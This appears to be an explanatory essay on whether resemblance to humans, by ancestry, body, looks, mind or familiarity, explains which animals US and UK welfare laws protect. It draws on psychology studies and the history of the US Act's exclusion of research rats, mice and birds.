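# Resemblance to Humans as the Measure of Legal Protection for Animals

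## The laws, and five ways an animal can resemble a human

Animal welfare laws limit what people may do to the animals they keep, use or meet. Each law defines which creatures count as "animals", and the definition often differs from a biologist's. The Animal Welfare Act, the main US federal law on laboratory animals, covers a hamster in a research laboratory but not a mouse bred for research. In *Laboratory Animals*, a research guide for lawyers, Paulus-Jagric (2005) therefore asked whether the animals that laboratories use most are animals under the Act.

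A common explanation for such lines is that people protect the animals that most resemble humans. This fits the broad pattern that monkeys usually get more legal protection than fish, and fish more than crabs. If the explanation is right, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across the board, might copy the gaps in our concern for others if it copied that concern. But an animal can resemble humans in several ways that don't always go together, and other factors, such as cost, could produce much the same lines.

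### Four laws

The Congressional Research Service's *The Animal Welfare Act* (2023) begins its history of the US Act with stolen pets. One magazine article told of a family dog that was stolen and died in a medical research facility; another documented dealers abusing dogs, some of them former pets, that they sold to laboratories. In 1966, after those articles and years of lobbying, Congress passed a law covering dogs, cats, nonhuman primates, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits. In 1970 it added any other warm-blooded animal that the Secretary of Agriculture determines is being used for research, for exhibition or as a pet, but left out farm animals raised for food or fibre. The current text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, also excludes rats, mice and birds "bred for use in research". Congress wrote that exception into the statute in 2002, after the Department of Agriculture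 had long made it by regulation. The Act has never covered fish, reptiles, amphibians or invertebrates. It requires minimum standards of care and treatment for the animals it does cover, according to the National Agricultural Library's *Animal Welfare Act* page, and the Department's inspectors enforce them.

Britain covers the same subject with several laws. The *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* governs experiments. It defines a "protected animal" as any living vertebrate (an animal with a backbone) other than man, or any living cephalopod, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Ministers added cephalopods through *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012*. Protection starts two-thirds of the way through gestation or incubation for a mammal, bird or reptile, and once it can feed independently for a fish.

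The Animal Welfare Act 2006 is the general law against cruelty and neglect in England and Wales. It prohibits causing a protected animal unnecessary suffering and requires anyone responsible for an animal to look after its welfare. Section 1, *Animals to which the Act applies*, limits "animal" to vertebrates other than man. According to the explanatory notes in *Animal Welfare Act 2006* (2006) by Defra, the UK's environment and food department, this was because vertebrates were then "the only demonstrably sentient animals". Ministers may add a kind of invertebrate only if scientific evidence satisfies them that it can experience pain or suffering.

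Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, such as pain, pleasure, hunger or comfort. It differs from intelligence, so an unintelligent animal could still feel pain. A London School of Economics (LSE) review for the UK government also lists thirst, warmth, joy and excitement. The passage also appears in *UK declares shellfish sentient but with “no direct impact” on industry*, a news report by the campaign group Surge.

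The last of the four laws, the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, draws on that review. It covers all vertebrates except humans, all cephalopods, and all decapod crustaceans, the group that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps. Under the official *Commentary on provisions of Act*, all of these animals count as sentient. The Act sets up an Animal Sentience Committee, which may report on whether the government has had "all due regard" to the effect of a policy on animals' welfare, and the minister must respond in Parliament within three months. The Act gives animals recognition (a law's statement that an animal is sentient) but not protection (an enforceable limit on what people may do to it), so it does not forbid anyone to boil a crab alive.

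### What a scope definition does

A scope definition is the clause of a law that sets which creatures count as "animals" under that law. The law's other clauses, including any ban on cruelty, apply only to those creatures.

The Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* (2026) shows the effect by comparing UK laws. A crab is an animal under the 2022 Act but not under the 1986 or 2006 Acts. A British scientist may therefore carry out painful procedures on crabs without a licence, an ethical review or any weighing of the harm against the benefit. A honeybee falls outside all three laws, but it is an animal under the Zoo Licensing Act 1981, which defines an animal as any many-celled organism that is not a plant or a fungus. The committee says such discrepancies cannot be justified on scientific grounds.

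Laws have different purposes, and the 1981 zoo law may define animals widely only because zoos keep many kinds of them. Its coverage of insects therefore doesn't show that Parliament sympathised with them. A fair test compares two animals under the same law and in the same use, which is why the hamster and the mouse are a useful pair.

Protection can also depend on something other than species. The cruelty offences in the 2006 Act cover any animal of a kind commonly domesticated in the British Islands, whether or not anyone controls it, so Defra's notes include stray dogs and feral cats. An animal of a wild kind is covered only while it is under human control or not living in the wild, so a fox living in the same alley as a feral cat is not protected. The US Act covers rabbits raised as pets or for research but not those raised for meat. It covers all dogs, including those used for hunting,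 security or breeding.

### Four kinds of resemblance, and familiarity

Resemblance by ancestry is closeness on the evolutionary tree, measured by the time since two species last shared an ancestor. Resemblance of body is shared anatomy and physiology, such as warm blood, a backbone or a similar nervous system. Resemblance of looks and behaviour is the likeness an untrained person can see or hear. *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* (Ragusa, 2025), a review of the psychology, points to faces, eyes, voices and movements like our own. Resemblance of mind is shared mental capacities, such as reasoning, memory, social bonds or feeling.

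Familiarity is the closeness that comes from living with an animal or, as Ragusa adds, from growing up with stories and pictures of it. Unlike the others, it is not a resemblance, though people easily mistake it for one. A dog owner who finds the dog "almost human" may be responding to ten years of living together.

Ancestry is the only one of the five with a ready-made numerical measure. Biologists estimate how long ago two species last shared an ancestor by counting the differences between their genes or proteins and using dated fossils to convert the count into years, a method called the molecular clock. *TimeTree 5* (Kumar, Suleski and colleagues, 2022) describes the TimeTree database, which gathers such estimates from 4,075 articles and gives the median across studies for any pair of species.

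The first four dates in the table all come from one genetics paper, *Ancient evolutionary origins of epigenetic regulation associated with posttraumatic stress disorder*. The date for the trout is the TimeTree range for the split between a sea turtle and a zebrafish, from *Chromosome-Level Analysis of the Pelochelys cantorii Genome Provides Insights to Its Immunity*, because humans are on the turtle's side of that split and trout are on the zebrafish's. The date for the octopus, crab and honeybee is the TimeTree median for the split between humans and fruit flies, from *Roadmap to the study of gene and protein phylogeny and evolution*, because all three are on the fly's side. The column on faces is a rough judgement of how easily an untrained person could read feeling in the animal's face.

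| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans (million years ago) | Backbone | Warm blood | Readable face | Usual relation to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 7.2 | yes | yes | yes | zoo animal, formerly common in research |
| Mouse | 83.3 | yes | yes | slightly | laboratory animal, pest, sometimes a pet |
| Dog | 92.0 | yes | yes | yes | pet, working animal |
| Chicken | 324.5 | yes | yes | slightly | food |
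| Trout | 423–440 | yes | no | hardly | food, sport |
| Octopus | about 694 (630–830) | no | no | eyes only | food, aquarium and research animal |
| Crab | about 694 (630–830) | no | no | no | food |
| Honeybee | about 694 (630–830) | no | no | no | honey, pollination |

The oldest dates are the least certain. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses redated fossils to recalibrate the molecular clock. It estimates that our line split from that of the octopus, crab and bee between 553 and 574 million years ago, more than 100 million years later than the TimeTree median. The order of the table is the same with either date.

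The mouse is more closely related to humans than the dog is. The margin is small, and *The genome of the naturally evolved obesity-prone Ossabaw miniature pig* gives overlapping TimeTree ranges for their splits from the human line, roughly 85–97 million years ago for the mouse and 91–101 for the dog. The order is based on the branching of the evolutionary tree. Primates and rodents shared ancestors for about 8.7 million years, by the genetics paper's dating, after the dog's line had split off. Hamsters, guinea pigs and rabbits are on the mouse's branch, and all four animals are equally related to us because their lines separated from each other only after the split from ours.

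The other kinds of resemblance don't always go together either. A chicken and a lizard are equally distant from humans by ancestry, since their lines separated from each other some 40 million years after leaving ours, but only the chicken is warm-blooded. A law that covers only warm-blooded animals, as the US Act does, therefore follows bodily resemblance rather than ancestry. Looks can also mislead people about kinship. *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre, 2019) gives the example of the coelacanth, a deep-sea fish that people see as more like a trout than like a person, although it is more closely related to the person. The paper stresses that relatedness and overall similarity are different concepts, though they tend to go together.

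Animals' minds can also resemble ours without a close evolutionary relationship. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* compares working memory, the short-term store for information in use, in humans, archerfish, jumping spiders, honeybees, octopuses and nematode worms, and finds its properties closely similar in all six. The paper attributes this similarity to inheritance from a common ancestor that lived about 640 million years ago. Working memory might instead have evolved more than once, but the resemblance would be the same either way. A memory test cannot show whether these animals' feelings are also like ours.

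### The claim and its rivals

If resemblance to humans determines legal protection, the animals most like us should be the best protected. This claim can be tested separately for each kind of resemblance, and the American laboratory mouse, which has less protection than the hamster or the dog, is difficult to explain under any of them. The mouse is as closely related to humans as the hamster is, and more closely than the dog, so by ancestry it should have as much protection as either. Like the hamster, it is a small warm-blooded rodent, and nothing obvious about its mind ranks it lower. The hamster's round face and short tail may make it look slightly more human, but it would take good evidence to show that Congress drew the line on that basis.

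Familiarity better explains why the law treats hamsters and mice differently. People keep hamsters as pets and mostly meet mice as pests, and the law began as a response to pet theft. But familiarity doesn't easily explain why Congress excluded only mice bred for research, and not those sold as pets, when it could have excluded all mice. Two mice from the same litter could differ in legal status while resembling humans equally.

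That wording fits explanations unrelated to likeness. One is the cost of compliance. Covering an animal brings inspections, records and housing standards, so a legislature will hesitate to impose new costs on many laboratories and will leave the research mouse out. The number of animals used would lead to the same result, since the animals that laboratories use most would be the least protected, however cheap the rules for each one. Economic use is a broader explanation. It predicts weak protection wherever an industry depends on the animal, which accounts for the exclusion of farm animals and research mice, and for the better protection of pet mice. The Animal Sentience Committee expects human interests, "primarily economic", to come into play whenever anyone proposes to widen the scope of a law.

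There is some direct evidence that legislators had such things in mind. When Congress wrote the exclusion into the Act in 2002, it also ordered a report on what including rats, mice and birds would mean. Under the requirements, which govinfo prints beneath the definition, the report had to cover the number of animals and of institutions using them, the extra costs to breeders and laboratories, the extra money for inspectors, and ways to reduce the burden, but not whether the animals feel pain.

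The remaining rival explanation is that laws cover the animals that science shows to be sentient. If so, every such law should cover the mouse, a mammal whose capacity for pain few scientists doubt. In Britain, the 1986 Act protects a laboratory mouse on the same terms as a hamster. In the United States, only a separate Public Health Service policy covers the mouse, and it applies to certain federally funded research. The evidence about mice is the same in both countries, so it cannot by itself explain why the laws differ. Cost, in turn, does not explain the British law, because British laboratories also use mice in bulk and Parliament covered them anyway.

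## Which likenesses make people care about an animal

If likeness to humans shapes animal law, it probably does so through people's feelings, because legislators answer to voters and campaigners. Since at least the early 1990s, psychologists have studied how likeness affects people's concern for animals. *Psychological Mechanisms in the Human Use of Animals* (Plous, 1993) is an early source for the view that people favour species they see as similar to themselves. According to *Prejudice Towards Animals*, Faunalytics' summary for animal advocates, a later version of Plous's work has a section on the "similarity principle" and compares prejudice against animals with prejudice against human outgroups, the groups that people don't see as their own.

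A chimpanzee resembles a person in ancestry, body, looks and mind, so a preference for chimpanzees over trout doesn't show which likeness matters. To find out, researchers need to compare animals that resemble humans in some of these ways but not others, or run experiments that change one likeness and leave the rest alone.

### Ancestry and appearance

In late 2018 Miralles and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of 52 species (humans, 46 other animals, four plants and a fungus), each shown in four pictures of different adults. Each rater saw 22 random pairs, with no names or other information, and answered the same question about every pair. The researchers asked 1,134 raters whose feelings or emotions they felt better able to understand, and called this empathy. They asked the other 1,213 which of the two they would save first if both were in danger of death, and called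 this compassion. A species' score is the share of its pairings in which raters picked it.

Empathy scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91. They were lower for species whose last common ancestor with humans lived longer ago, but levelled off at about 611 million years. Compassion scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.79, fell more slowly and levelled off at about 565 million years. Both turning points are rough estimates, with 95% confidence intervals of 518 to 703 million years for empathy and 413 to 797 million for compassion. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.87, where 1 is the maximum.

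The raters could not see ancestry in a photograph, so they must have responded to something visible that goes with it. Miralles and colleagues suggest that people respond to external features they recognise as matching their own, and that close relatives have more of these. The lowest scores support this. Starfish and their relatives, and shellfish such as scallops, are more closely related to humans than jellyfish or plants are, but they have lost the obvious head and left-right symmetry that most animals show, and their empathy scores were as low as those of plants. On this evidence, ancestry predicts empathy well because it is a good proxy for visible resemblance.

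The decline was also gradual, with no sudden drop between animals and plants or between vertebrates and invertebrates, where Britain's 1986 and 2006 Acts originally drew their lines. So public sympathy could explain why legislators gave monkeys more protection than fish, and fish more than crabs, but not why they first limited protection to vertebrates. Ancestry also doesn't explain why the 2022 Act covers crabs but not honeybees, since the two are equally distantly related to us.

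Miralles and colleagues kept only adult raters of European nationality, and they say they would need to test hunter-gatherers or herders before extending the result to all people. They also left out domestic species, because breeders had probably already shaped those animals to suit human tastes, and avoided animals made famous by films and television. These exclusions make for a cleaner test of likeness, but they also mean that no rater chose between a dog and a mouse, which is the kind of choice lawmakers make when they write animal laws.

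Ragusa's review of this literature is less careful, naming dogs, cats and horses as animals that get more empathy than reptiles, fish or insects because they are evolutionarily closer to us. These are animals people live with, which come most readily to mind as examples. They are closer to us than lizards are, but mice and rats are closer still, and few people feel more for a rat than for a horse.

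### Young faces, size and danger

Some visible cues that make people care about an animal have little to do with how closely it is related to us. Miralles and colleagues used only photographs of adults because earlier studies had found that people feel more empathy for mammals with juvenile traits. Researchers call the persistence of infant-like features in an adult neoteny. Features such as big eyes in a round face resemble those of a human baby, but a puppy has more of them than a grown chimpanzee, even though the chimpanzee is more closely related to us.

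Size also seems to matter. The great white shark got a high compassion score for an animal so distantly related to us, with emotions so hard to read, and the oak scored far higher than the other plants. Both are large, and earlier studies found that people prefer larger vertebrate species. Miralles and colleagues suggest that the oak's long life, symbolic importance or upright, faintly human shape might also explain its score, but their data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

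By contrast, the tick's compassion score was well below those of other invertebrates, although raters understood its feelings about as well as theirs, which was hardly at all. The obvious reason is that people dislike parasites. Danger alone doesn't lower concern, since the shark is dangerous too.

Likeness can even put people off. Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, but when Beatson and Halloran showed people a video of bonobos mating, the viewers felt negatively about the species afterwards. One possible explanation is that people are uncomfortable when an animal reminds them too plainly of themselves.

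### The direction of the comparison

How similar an animal seems to a person also depends on how the comparison is framed. *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern* (Bastian, Costello and colleagues, 2012) opens with an Australian advertisement that stressed how much people have in common with animals in order to sell beef and lamb. In it, the actor Sam Neill danced with an orangutan and called the taste for red meat an instinct.

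Their explanation comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's account of how people judge similarity. People compare the thing under discussion, the subject, with a reference point, and features that only the subject has reduce the perceived similarity more than features that only the reference point has. People know far more about humans than about animals. When they ask how humans are like animals, the human is the subject, many of its known features go unmatched, and the two seem far apart. When they ask how animals are like humans, the animal is the subject, few of its known features go unmatched, and the two seem close.

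Bastian and colleagues ran three studies. In the first, students wrote an essay about how humans and animals are similar, and the researchers sorted the essays by whether they likened animals to humans or humans to animals. In the second, students read an editorial that made one comparison or the other. In the third, the researchers told students which comparison to write about, and a control group wrote about telephones and computers. Everyone then marked, on a list of common animals, those they felt morally obliged to show concern for. In the table, d is the difference between the first two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

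| Study | Students analysed | "Animals are like humans" | "Humans are like animals" | Control | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Own choice of direction | 36 | 20.4 animals | 14.1 | none | 0.94 |
| 2. Editorial | 49 | 15.0 | 10.1 | none | 0.71 |
| 3. Assigned essay | 109 | 14.6 | 10.7 | 10.9 | 0.67 |

The third study is the most informative because it had a control group. Compared with that group, likening animals to humans raised students' concern for animals, while likening humans to animals did not change it. The students whose concern rose also agreed less with statements in favour of using animals, such as raising cattle for food.

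These are large effects from small groups of students, and such effects often shrink when a study is repeated with more people. In the second study, the researchers dropped two people from the "humans are like animals" group because each had marked more than 23 animals. Including them would raise that group's average from 10.1 to about 11.2 and narrow the gap by almost a quarter. No one seems to have published a direct replication. A further claim, that the wider concern extends to marginalised groups of people, has been partly tested. Zhou, Bowie and colleagues (2024), in *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults*, described animals as having human-like mental states and found that this did not reduce openly dehumanising attitudes.

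### Perceived mind

When Bastian and colleagues asked students to rate the mind of a cow or a sheep, those in the "animals are like humans" groups gave it more capacity for sensation, such as pain, hunger and fear, but not reliably more intellect, such as planning or reasoning. Once the researchers took the sensation ratings into account, the effect of the direction of the comparison on concern shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. So part of the effect of likeness may come from a belief that the animal can feel.

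More recent work also divides perceived mind into the capacity to feel, which psychologists call "experience", and the capacity to plan and act, which they call "agency". *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* reports experiments in which people compared torture with killing, for human and animal victims. In the second experiment, people consistently rated torture as worse than killing for animal victims, and gave relatively more weight to killing for human victims. The more agency people saw in a victim, the worse they thought killing was by comparison, and the more experience they saw, the worse they thought torture was. Welfare laws follow much the same pattern, since they limit how much an animal may suffer but mostly let its owner kill it.

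*Affective and Cognitive Animal Empathy* (2026) distinguishes between mirroring an animal's emotions and understanding its mind. Mirroring was particularly associated with avoiding meat such as chicken, while understanding better predicted how many kinds of animal people believed they had obligations to. This suggests that knowledge could extend concern to animals whose faces people can't read. Ragusa's review similarly reports that people often feel more compassion and respect once they learn about the intelligence of octopuses or the parental care of fish. But this evidence consists of correlations and a reviewer's summary, and people who already care about animals may be more likely to learn about them.

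How much people care about an animal does not depend only on the mind they perceive in it. In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) studied speciesism, which means giving individuals different moral worth because of their species. They built a six-item questionnaire to measure it, with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans". Then they asked 140 Americans to divide 100 points between two charities, each of which could spare one individual a day of pain and suffering for $10. They donated $100 in proportion to the answers, so the choices had a small real effect.

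Participants gave 68 points to humans and 32 to animals, and 69 to dogs and 31 to pigs. Between severely mentally disabled humans and chimpanzees, they gave the humans 72 points and the chimpanzees 28, although they rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent (67 against 54 out of 100) and about equally able to suffer. Based on those beliefs about their minds, the chimpanzees should have received at least half the points, but participants favoured the group that belonged to the human species.

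The questionnaire score predicted these choices even after the researchers allowed for participants' beliefs about intelligence and suffering. For choices between humans and animals, this is nearly a tautology, because someone who agrees that animals always count for less will naturally give less to animals. The result is more informative for choices between dogs and pigs, which the six items don't mention.

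Mental capacity still affects how much people care about an animal. In *Humans first* (2022), participants gave more moral weight to individuals with higher mental capacities when all else was equal, but thought that mental capacity mattered more for animals than for humans. In *Children Value Animals More Than Adults Do* (2024), Paruzel-Czachura, Maier and colleagues gave 412 Polish adults and children, the children aged six to nine, dilemmas that set humans against dogs or chimpanzees. The children valued the animals more than the adults did, as American children had in earlier research. Some of the priority that adults give to their own species may therefore be learned.

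### How eating an animal changes the mind people see in it

People care about an animal when they see a mind like their own in it, but their motives can also affect how much of a mind they see. Someone who likes meat and dislikes harming animals can ease the conflict by deciding that the animal has less of a mind to harm. Psychologists call the discomfort cognitive dissonance, and the combination of caring about animals and eating them the meat paradox.

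*Don't mind meat?*, by Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, used small groups of students to test whether people are less willing to eat animals they credit with more mind. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, by Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), repeated the first two of the three studies with 959 American meat-eaters, following a plan published in advance. In one part, each person rated eight animals from a list of 32 on their mental capacities, whether they would eat the animal and how wrong eating it would be. Across the 32 animals, those with more perceived mind were rated less edible (a correlation of −0.45, against −0.42 in the original) and more wrong to eat (about 0.8 in both).

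The other part was a true experiment. Each person saw a picture of a cow and a picture of a lamb. One caption said the animal would move to other paddocks and graze, and the other said it would go to an abattoir and end up as meat in supermarkets. Which animal got which caption was random, and nothing about either animal changed except its described future. People saw less mind in the animal bound for the abattoir, with a d of 0.30, somewhat below the original's 0.40. The effect is modest, but the large sample makes the estimate fairly precise (0.24 to 0.37).

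In *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing* (Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian, 2011), people read about an animal in a distant country. The text varied in whether it classed the animal as food, whether the animal died, and whether humans were responsible for its death. Classing the animal as food was enough to lower its perceived capacity to suffer, but its death and human responsibility for it were not. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010), people ate either dried beef or dried nuts. Those who ate the beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and judged a cow to have lower moral status.

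This complicates any argument from correlations. If a survey finds that people think pigs have simpler minds than dogs and also care less about pigs, they may care less because pigs seem less like us. Or they may eat pigs because of custom and price, and come to see them as duller as a result. In the donation study, people rated dogs slightly higher than pigs on capacity to suffer (91 against 87 out of 100) and intelligence (55 against 51), and the food effect alone might produce gaps of about that size.

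The randomised framing studies avoid this problem because the researchers set the direction of comparison. The photograph study mostly avoids it, though a rater who recognised a shrimp or a scallop may have thought of it as food. An effect of 0.30 is much too small to explain the whole gap between a chimpanzee and a trout. Causation probably runs in both directions.

The law may partly determine how much like us an animal seems. A statute that leaves out farm animals helps keep them in the category of food, and people see less mind in animals they class as food, which makes the omission look reasonable. The experiments tested only food, so it is a guess that the label "laboratory animal" has the same effect. But Plous found a similar pattern in 1996, when psychologists' ethical worries about experiments were mainly about pets and primates, and much less about the rats and mice that laboratories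 use most.

### Familiarity

Dogs and pigs are a useful comparison because they resemble humans equally in most ways. They are on the same branch of the evolutionary tree, so they are equally related to humans. Both are warm-blooded mammals, and Caviola and colleagues cite research that found their mental and emotional abilities comparable. People still gave dogs more than twice as much as pigs.

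Gradidge (2022) calls this preference pet speciesism in her doctoral thesis, *The Effect of Species on Perceptions of Animals*. She lists six possible causes, including familiarity, similarity to humans, an animal's status as a pet and its status as a source of profit, and notes that earlier research had shown that the preference exists but not why. Familiarity is the most likely explanation for a dog's advantage over a pig, but it is hard to separate from the fact that dogs are kept as pets and pigs are eaten.

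The preference for dogs over other animals looks more like a gut reaction than a considered view. *Liking but devaluing animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) reports five studies, with 3,288 participants, in which some people were asked to think emotionally and others deliberately. Those asked to think emotionally favoured humans over animals less, but dogs over other animals more. Caviola and Capraro suggest that people like animals, especially dogs, but on reflection give dogs, chimpanzees, elephants and pigs roughly equal status, below humans. If so, laws that follow a public outcry should favour pets more than laws that come from a committee's review. The US Act, which was prompted by thefts of dogs, fits that pattern, but it is only one case.

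People can feel as strongly for pets as for other people. In *Harming Cats and Dogs*, Burke, Peter-Hagene and colleagues (2023) gave jury-eligible people accounts of abuse in which the victim was a cat, a dog, a baby or a woman. The abuse of a cat or a dog outraged them as much as the abuse of a woman, though they wanted to punish the abuser less when the victim was an animal.

Familiarity also varies between places and periods while the animals stay the same. Caviola and colleagues point out that people in China have eaten dogs and cats, which Western families treat as relatives, and that Hindus hold cows sacred while people in Western countries eat them. People in the West ate horses for centuries, and the horse's moral status rose as they stopped, although horses had not become more like humans.

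### The animals with extra protection

The same cues may appear in laws that protect certain animals beyond the general standard. British law on animal experiments has singled out dogs, cats and horses since Victorian times. The 1986 Act adds primates and lets researchers use any of these animals only if no other kind would do. The US Animal Welfare Act requires laboratories to give dogs exercise and to give primates surroundings that promote their psychological well-being. New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act 1999 allows research on great apes only with special approval, and only in the interests of the individual ape or its species. British ministers refuse as a matter of policy to license experiments on great apes. The EU's Directive 2010/63 on animal experiments bans research on great apes except in emergencies or to preserve the species, and also restricts research on other primates.

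| Animal | Extra protection in research | Closer kin to humans than a mouse? | Usual relation to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great apes | New Zealand, UK, US, EU | yes | zoo animal |
| Monkeys | UK, US, EU | yes | zoo and laboratory animal |
| Dogs | UK, US | no | pet, working animal |
| Cats | UK | no | pet |
| Horses | UK | no | riding, sport, work |
| Pigs | none of these | no | food |

People care about dogs, cats and horses because these animals are familiar. All three are only as closely related to us as pigs are, and less closely than mice and rats. One could still argue that dogs look more like us, because their faces are easier to read than rats' faces. Centuries of breeding have probably helped with that, which is why Miralles and colleagues kept domestic animals out of their photographs. But a horse has a long face with eyes at the sides, and does not obviously look more human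 than a pig. The horse differs from the pig in that people rode it, worked it and gave it a name. *A Rational Approach to Sentencing Offenders for Animal Cruelty* finds the same pattern in cruelty law, where companion animals generally have more protection than others, and argues that how humans use an animal should have no bearing on whether someone has treated it cruelly.

Primates are the best evidence that people care about animals that resemble humans. Few people have ever lived with a macaque, so familiarity can't explain much of the concern for them. The preamble to the EU directive explicitly gives likeness to humans as a reason for protection. It calls great apes the species closest to human beings, with the most advanced social and behavioural skills, and mentions the genetic closeness of other primates. US law also fits this explanation. Congress required exercise for dogs, which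 any dog owner would think of, but for primates it addressed psychological well-being. Advocates have gone to court on similar grounds for apes, and also for elephants, which are not closely related to humans.

Even this case doesn't show which likeness matters, because a chimpanzee is closer to humans than a dog is in ancestry, body, looks and mind, and the directive cites two of these together. The bans may also have been easier to adopt because few laboratories in Europe or New Zealand were using great apes at the time. Dogs, cats, horses and monkeys together make up only a small share of the animals in British experiments, although the special rules are one reason for the small numbers. Rats and mice make up most of the rest, and much biomedical research would stop if researchers could use a mouse only when no other animal would do.

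## Rats, mice and birds in the US Animal Welfare Act

The Animal Welfare Act covers only a small minority of the animals in American laboratories because it excludes rats, mice and birds bred for research. People fought over that exclusion for more than thirty years, and officials, judges, lobbyists and a senator all gave their reasons. Unlike experiments on students and online volunteers, their statements are direct evidence of why the law excludes these animals.

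### From six kinds of animal to every warm-blooded one

Members of Congress introduced 82 bills on animals in research in 1965 and 1966, by Paulus-Jagric's count, and some proposals would have covered every vertebrate in federally financed research. The law that Congress passed named only six kinds of animal: dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits. Congress included dogs and cats because of concern about pet theft. The committees' reports don't explain why the other four were chosen and other animals were not, according to Henry Cohen's 2006 history of the Act. Guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits may have been included partly because they are familiar as children's pets, but this is a guess.

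Lawyers disagreed about the 1970 amendment, which added any other warm-blooded animal that "the Secretary may determine is being used" for research or the other purposes the Act covers. On one reading, the Secretary of Agriculture decides only the factual question of whether people use a given kind of animal for these purposes, and if they do, the Act covers it. This reading would include mice, since laboratories clearly used them. On the other reading, he may choose which kinds to add, and when. Cohen considers only the first reading plausible. Both sides could quote the House committee's report, in which the committee promised "only limited and specifically defined exceptions" but also expected the Secretary to add species "as permitted by available funds and manpower".

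The Department of Agriculture took the second reading. Its December 1971 regulation excluded birds, rats, mice and aquatic animals, though the Department dropped the exclusion of aquatic animals in 1979. The Department received comments from 352 people on the draft, but the published rule did not explain the definition. When Paulus-Jagric asked for the comments in 2004, officials told her that the archive had probably destroyed them in 1991. So the reasons on record all come from later years, when the Department had to defend the exclusion.

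The exclusion of rats, mice and birds mattered more after 1985. Until then the Act had governed how laboratories housed and handled animals but not the experiments themselves. The 1985 amendments required researchers to minimise pain and distress, and to consider alternatives before any procedure likely to cause them. These duties applied to scientists working with hamsters but not to those working with mice.

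While the Department was rewriting its regulations to match, more than 1,000 people asked it to include all warm-blooded animals. It refused in 1989. It accepted that it had the authority to regulate rats, mice and birds, but said that writing standards for them would delay the rules it had already proposed. To make clear that the regulations did cover wild rats and mice, it limited the exclusion of rats and mice to animals of the genera *Rattus* and *Mus* that were "bred for use in research". The purpose-bred condition, which makes a mouse's legal status depend on why it was bred, began as this clarification.

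### Two lawsuits

In 1989 the Animal Legal Defense Fund and the Humane Society of the United States asked the Department to reconsider its exclusion of rats, mice and birds. The Department declined the following year, citing limited staff and money, and the two groups sued, together with two individuals. In 1992, in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Madigan*, a federal district judge ruled that the exclusion was "arbitrary and capricious" and violated the Act. The Department had told the court that it considered the number of animals, its resources and the likely cost of regulation. The judge replied that it could include the animals without spending much. Even if the Department never inspected them, he wrote, researchers would know from their inclusion that "the care of these animals is something for which they are legally accountable".

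The Department appealed, and in 1994 an appeals court threw the case out in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Espy* without deciding whether the exclusion was lawful. It held that none of the plaintiffs had the right to bring the case. A federal court hears a case only from someone with standing, meaning someone who has suffered or is about to suffer a real injury, which the defendant caused and the court could put right. In a challenge to a government agency, the injury must also fall within the "zone of interests" that the statute exists to protect. The judges, in the opinion that the Animal Legal & Historical Center publishes, took the plaintiffs one at a time:

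- Patricia Knowles, a psychobiologist, had worked with rats and mice and said she would see them abused again when she went back to research. She had left laboratory work six years earlier, and the court held that an injury that depended on her own future choice was not imminent.
- William Strauss, a lawyer, represented the community on a laboratory's oversight committee and complained that he had no standards by which to judge the treatment of rodents. The court saw no personal injury, only an attempt to make the government enforce a law.
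- The two organisations said that the exclusion deprived them of information that laboratories would otherwise have had to report. The court accepted that this could count as an injury, but not as one the Animal Welfare Act was meant to prevent.

The Department had chosen not to contest standing on appeal, but the judges raised the issue themselves. Their decision concerned only people, because a mouse cannot sue and someone must show that the treatment of the mouse has injured a human being.

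That became easier in 1998, when the same appeals court, in a case about the standards for captive primates, accepted that a person suffers an "aesthetic" injury by seeing an animal kept in inhumane conditions. The test was first met in a case about primates but soon helped rats and mice too, although it might be expected to favour animals whose distress people notice. In 1999 the Alternatives Research & Development Foundation, which promotes alternatives to animal experiments, sued over the old exclusion. In June 2000 a district judge relied heavily on the primate case in refusing to dismiss the suit.

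The Department settled in September 2000 because it thought it might well lose at trial. It promised to propose and complete a rule covering rats, mice and birds within a reasonable time and to pay part of the foundation's legal fees.

### Congress settles the question

The National Association for Biomedical Research (NABR), a lobby group for institutions that use laboratory animals, had asked to join the case and have the settlement undone, but the courts refused. Associations representing medical colleges, universities and experimental biologists also opposed the settlement.

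The research groups had more success with Congress. About a month after the settlement, a spending law barred the Department from using any of that year's money to change the definition of "animal". *Science* magazine reported that the groups had enlisted the dean of the University of Mississippi's medical centre, who telephoned Senator Thad Cochran of Mississippi. Paulus-Jagric could not confirm this from the official record, where the clause first appears in a bill by a congressman from New Mexico. The next year's spending law let the Department begin writing a rule but did not let it finish one before September 2002.

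On 12 February 2002 Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina proposed an amendment to the Farm Bill to write the exclusion of rats, mice and birds into the Act itself. NABR had sought the amendment, according to Animal People's *Rats, mice, birds, dogs and bears all lose* (2002). Helms told the Senate that lawsuits and petitions had browbeaten the Department of Agriculture, that a new rule covering these animals would compromise life-saving research, and that the extra reporting and paperwork would cost researchers up to $280 million a year. He called the campaigners "professional activists who delight in creating mischievous controversies".

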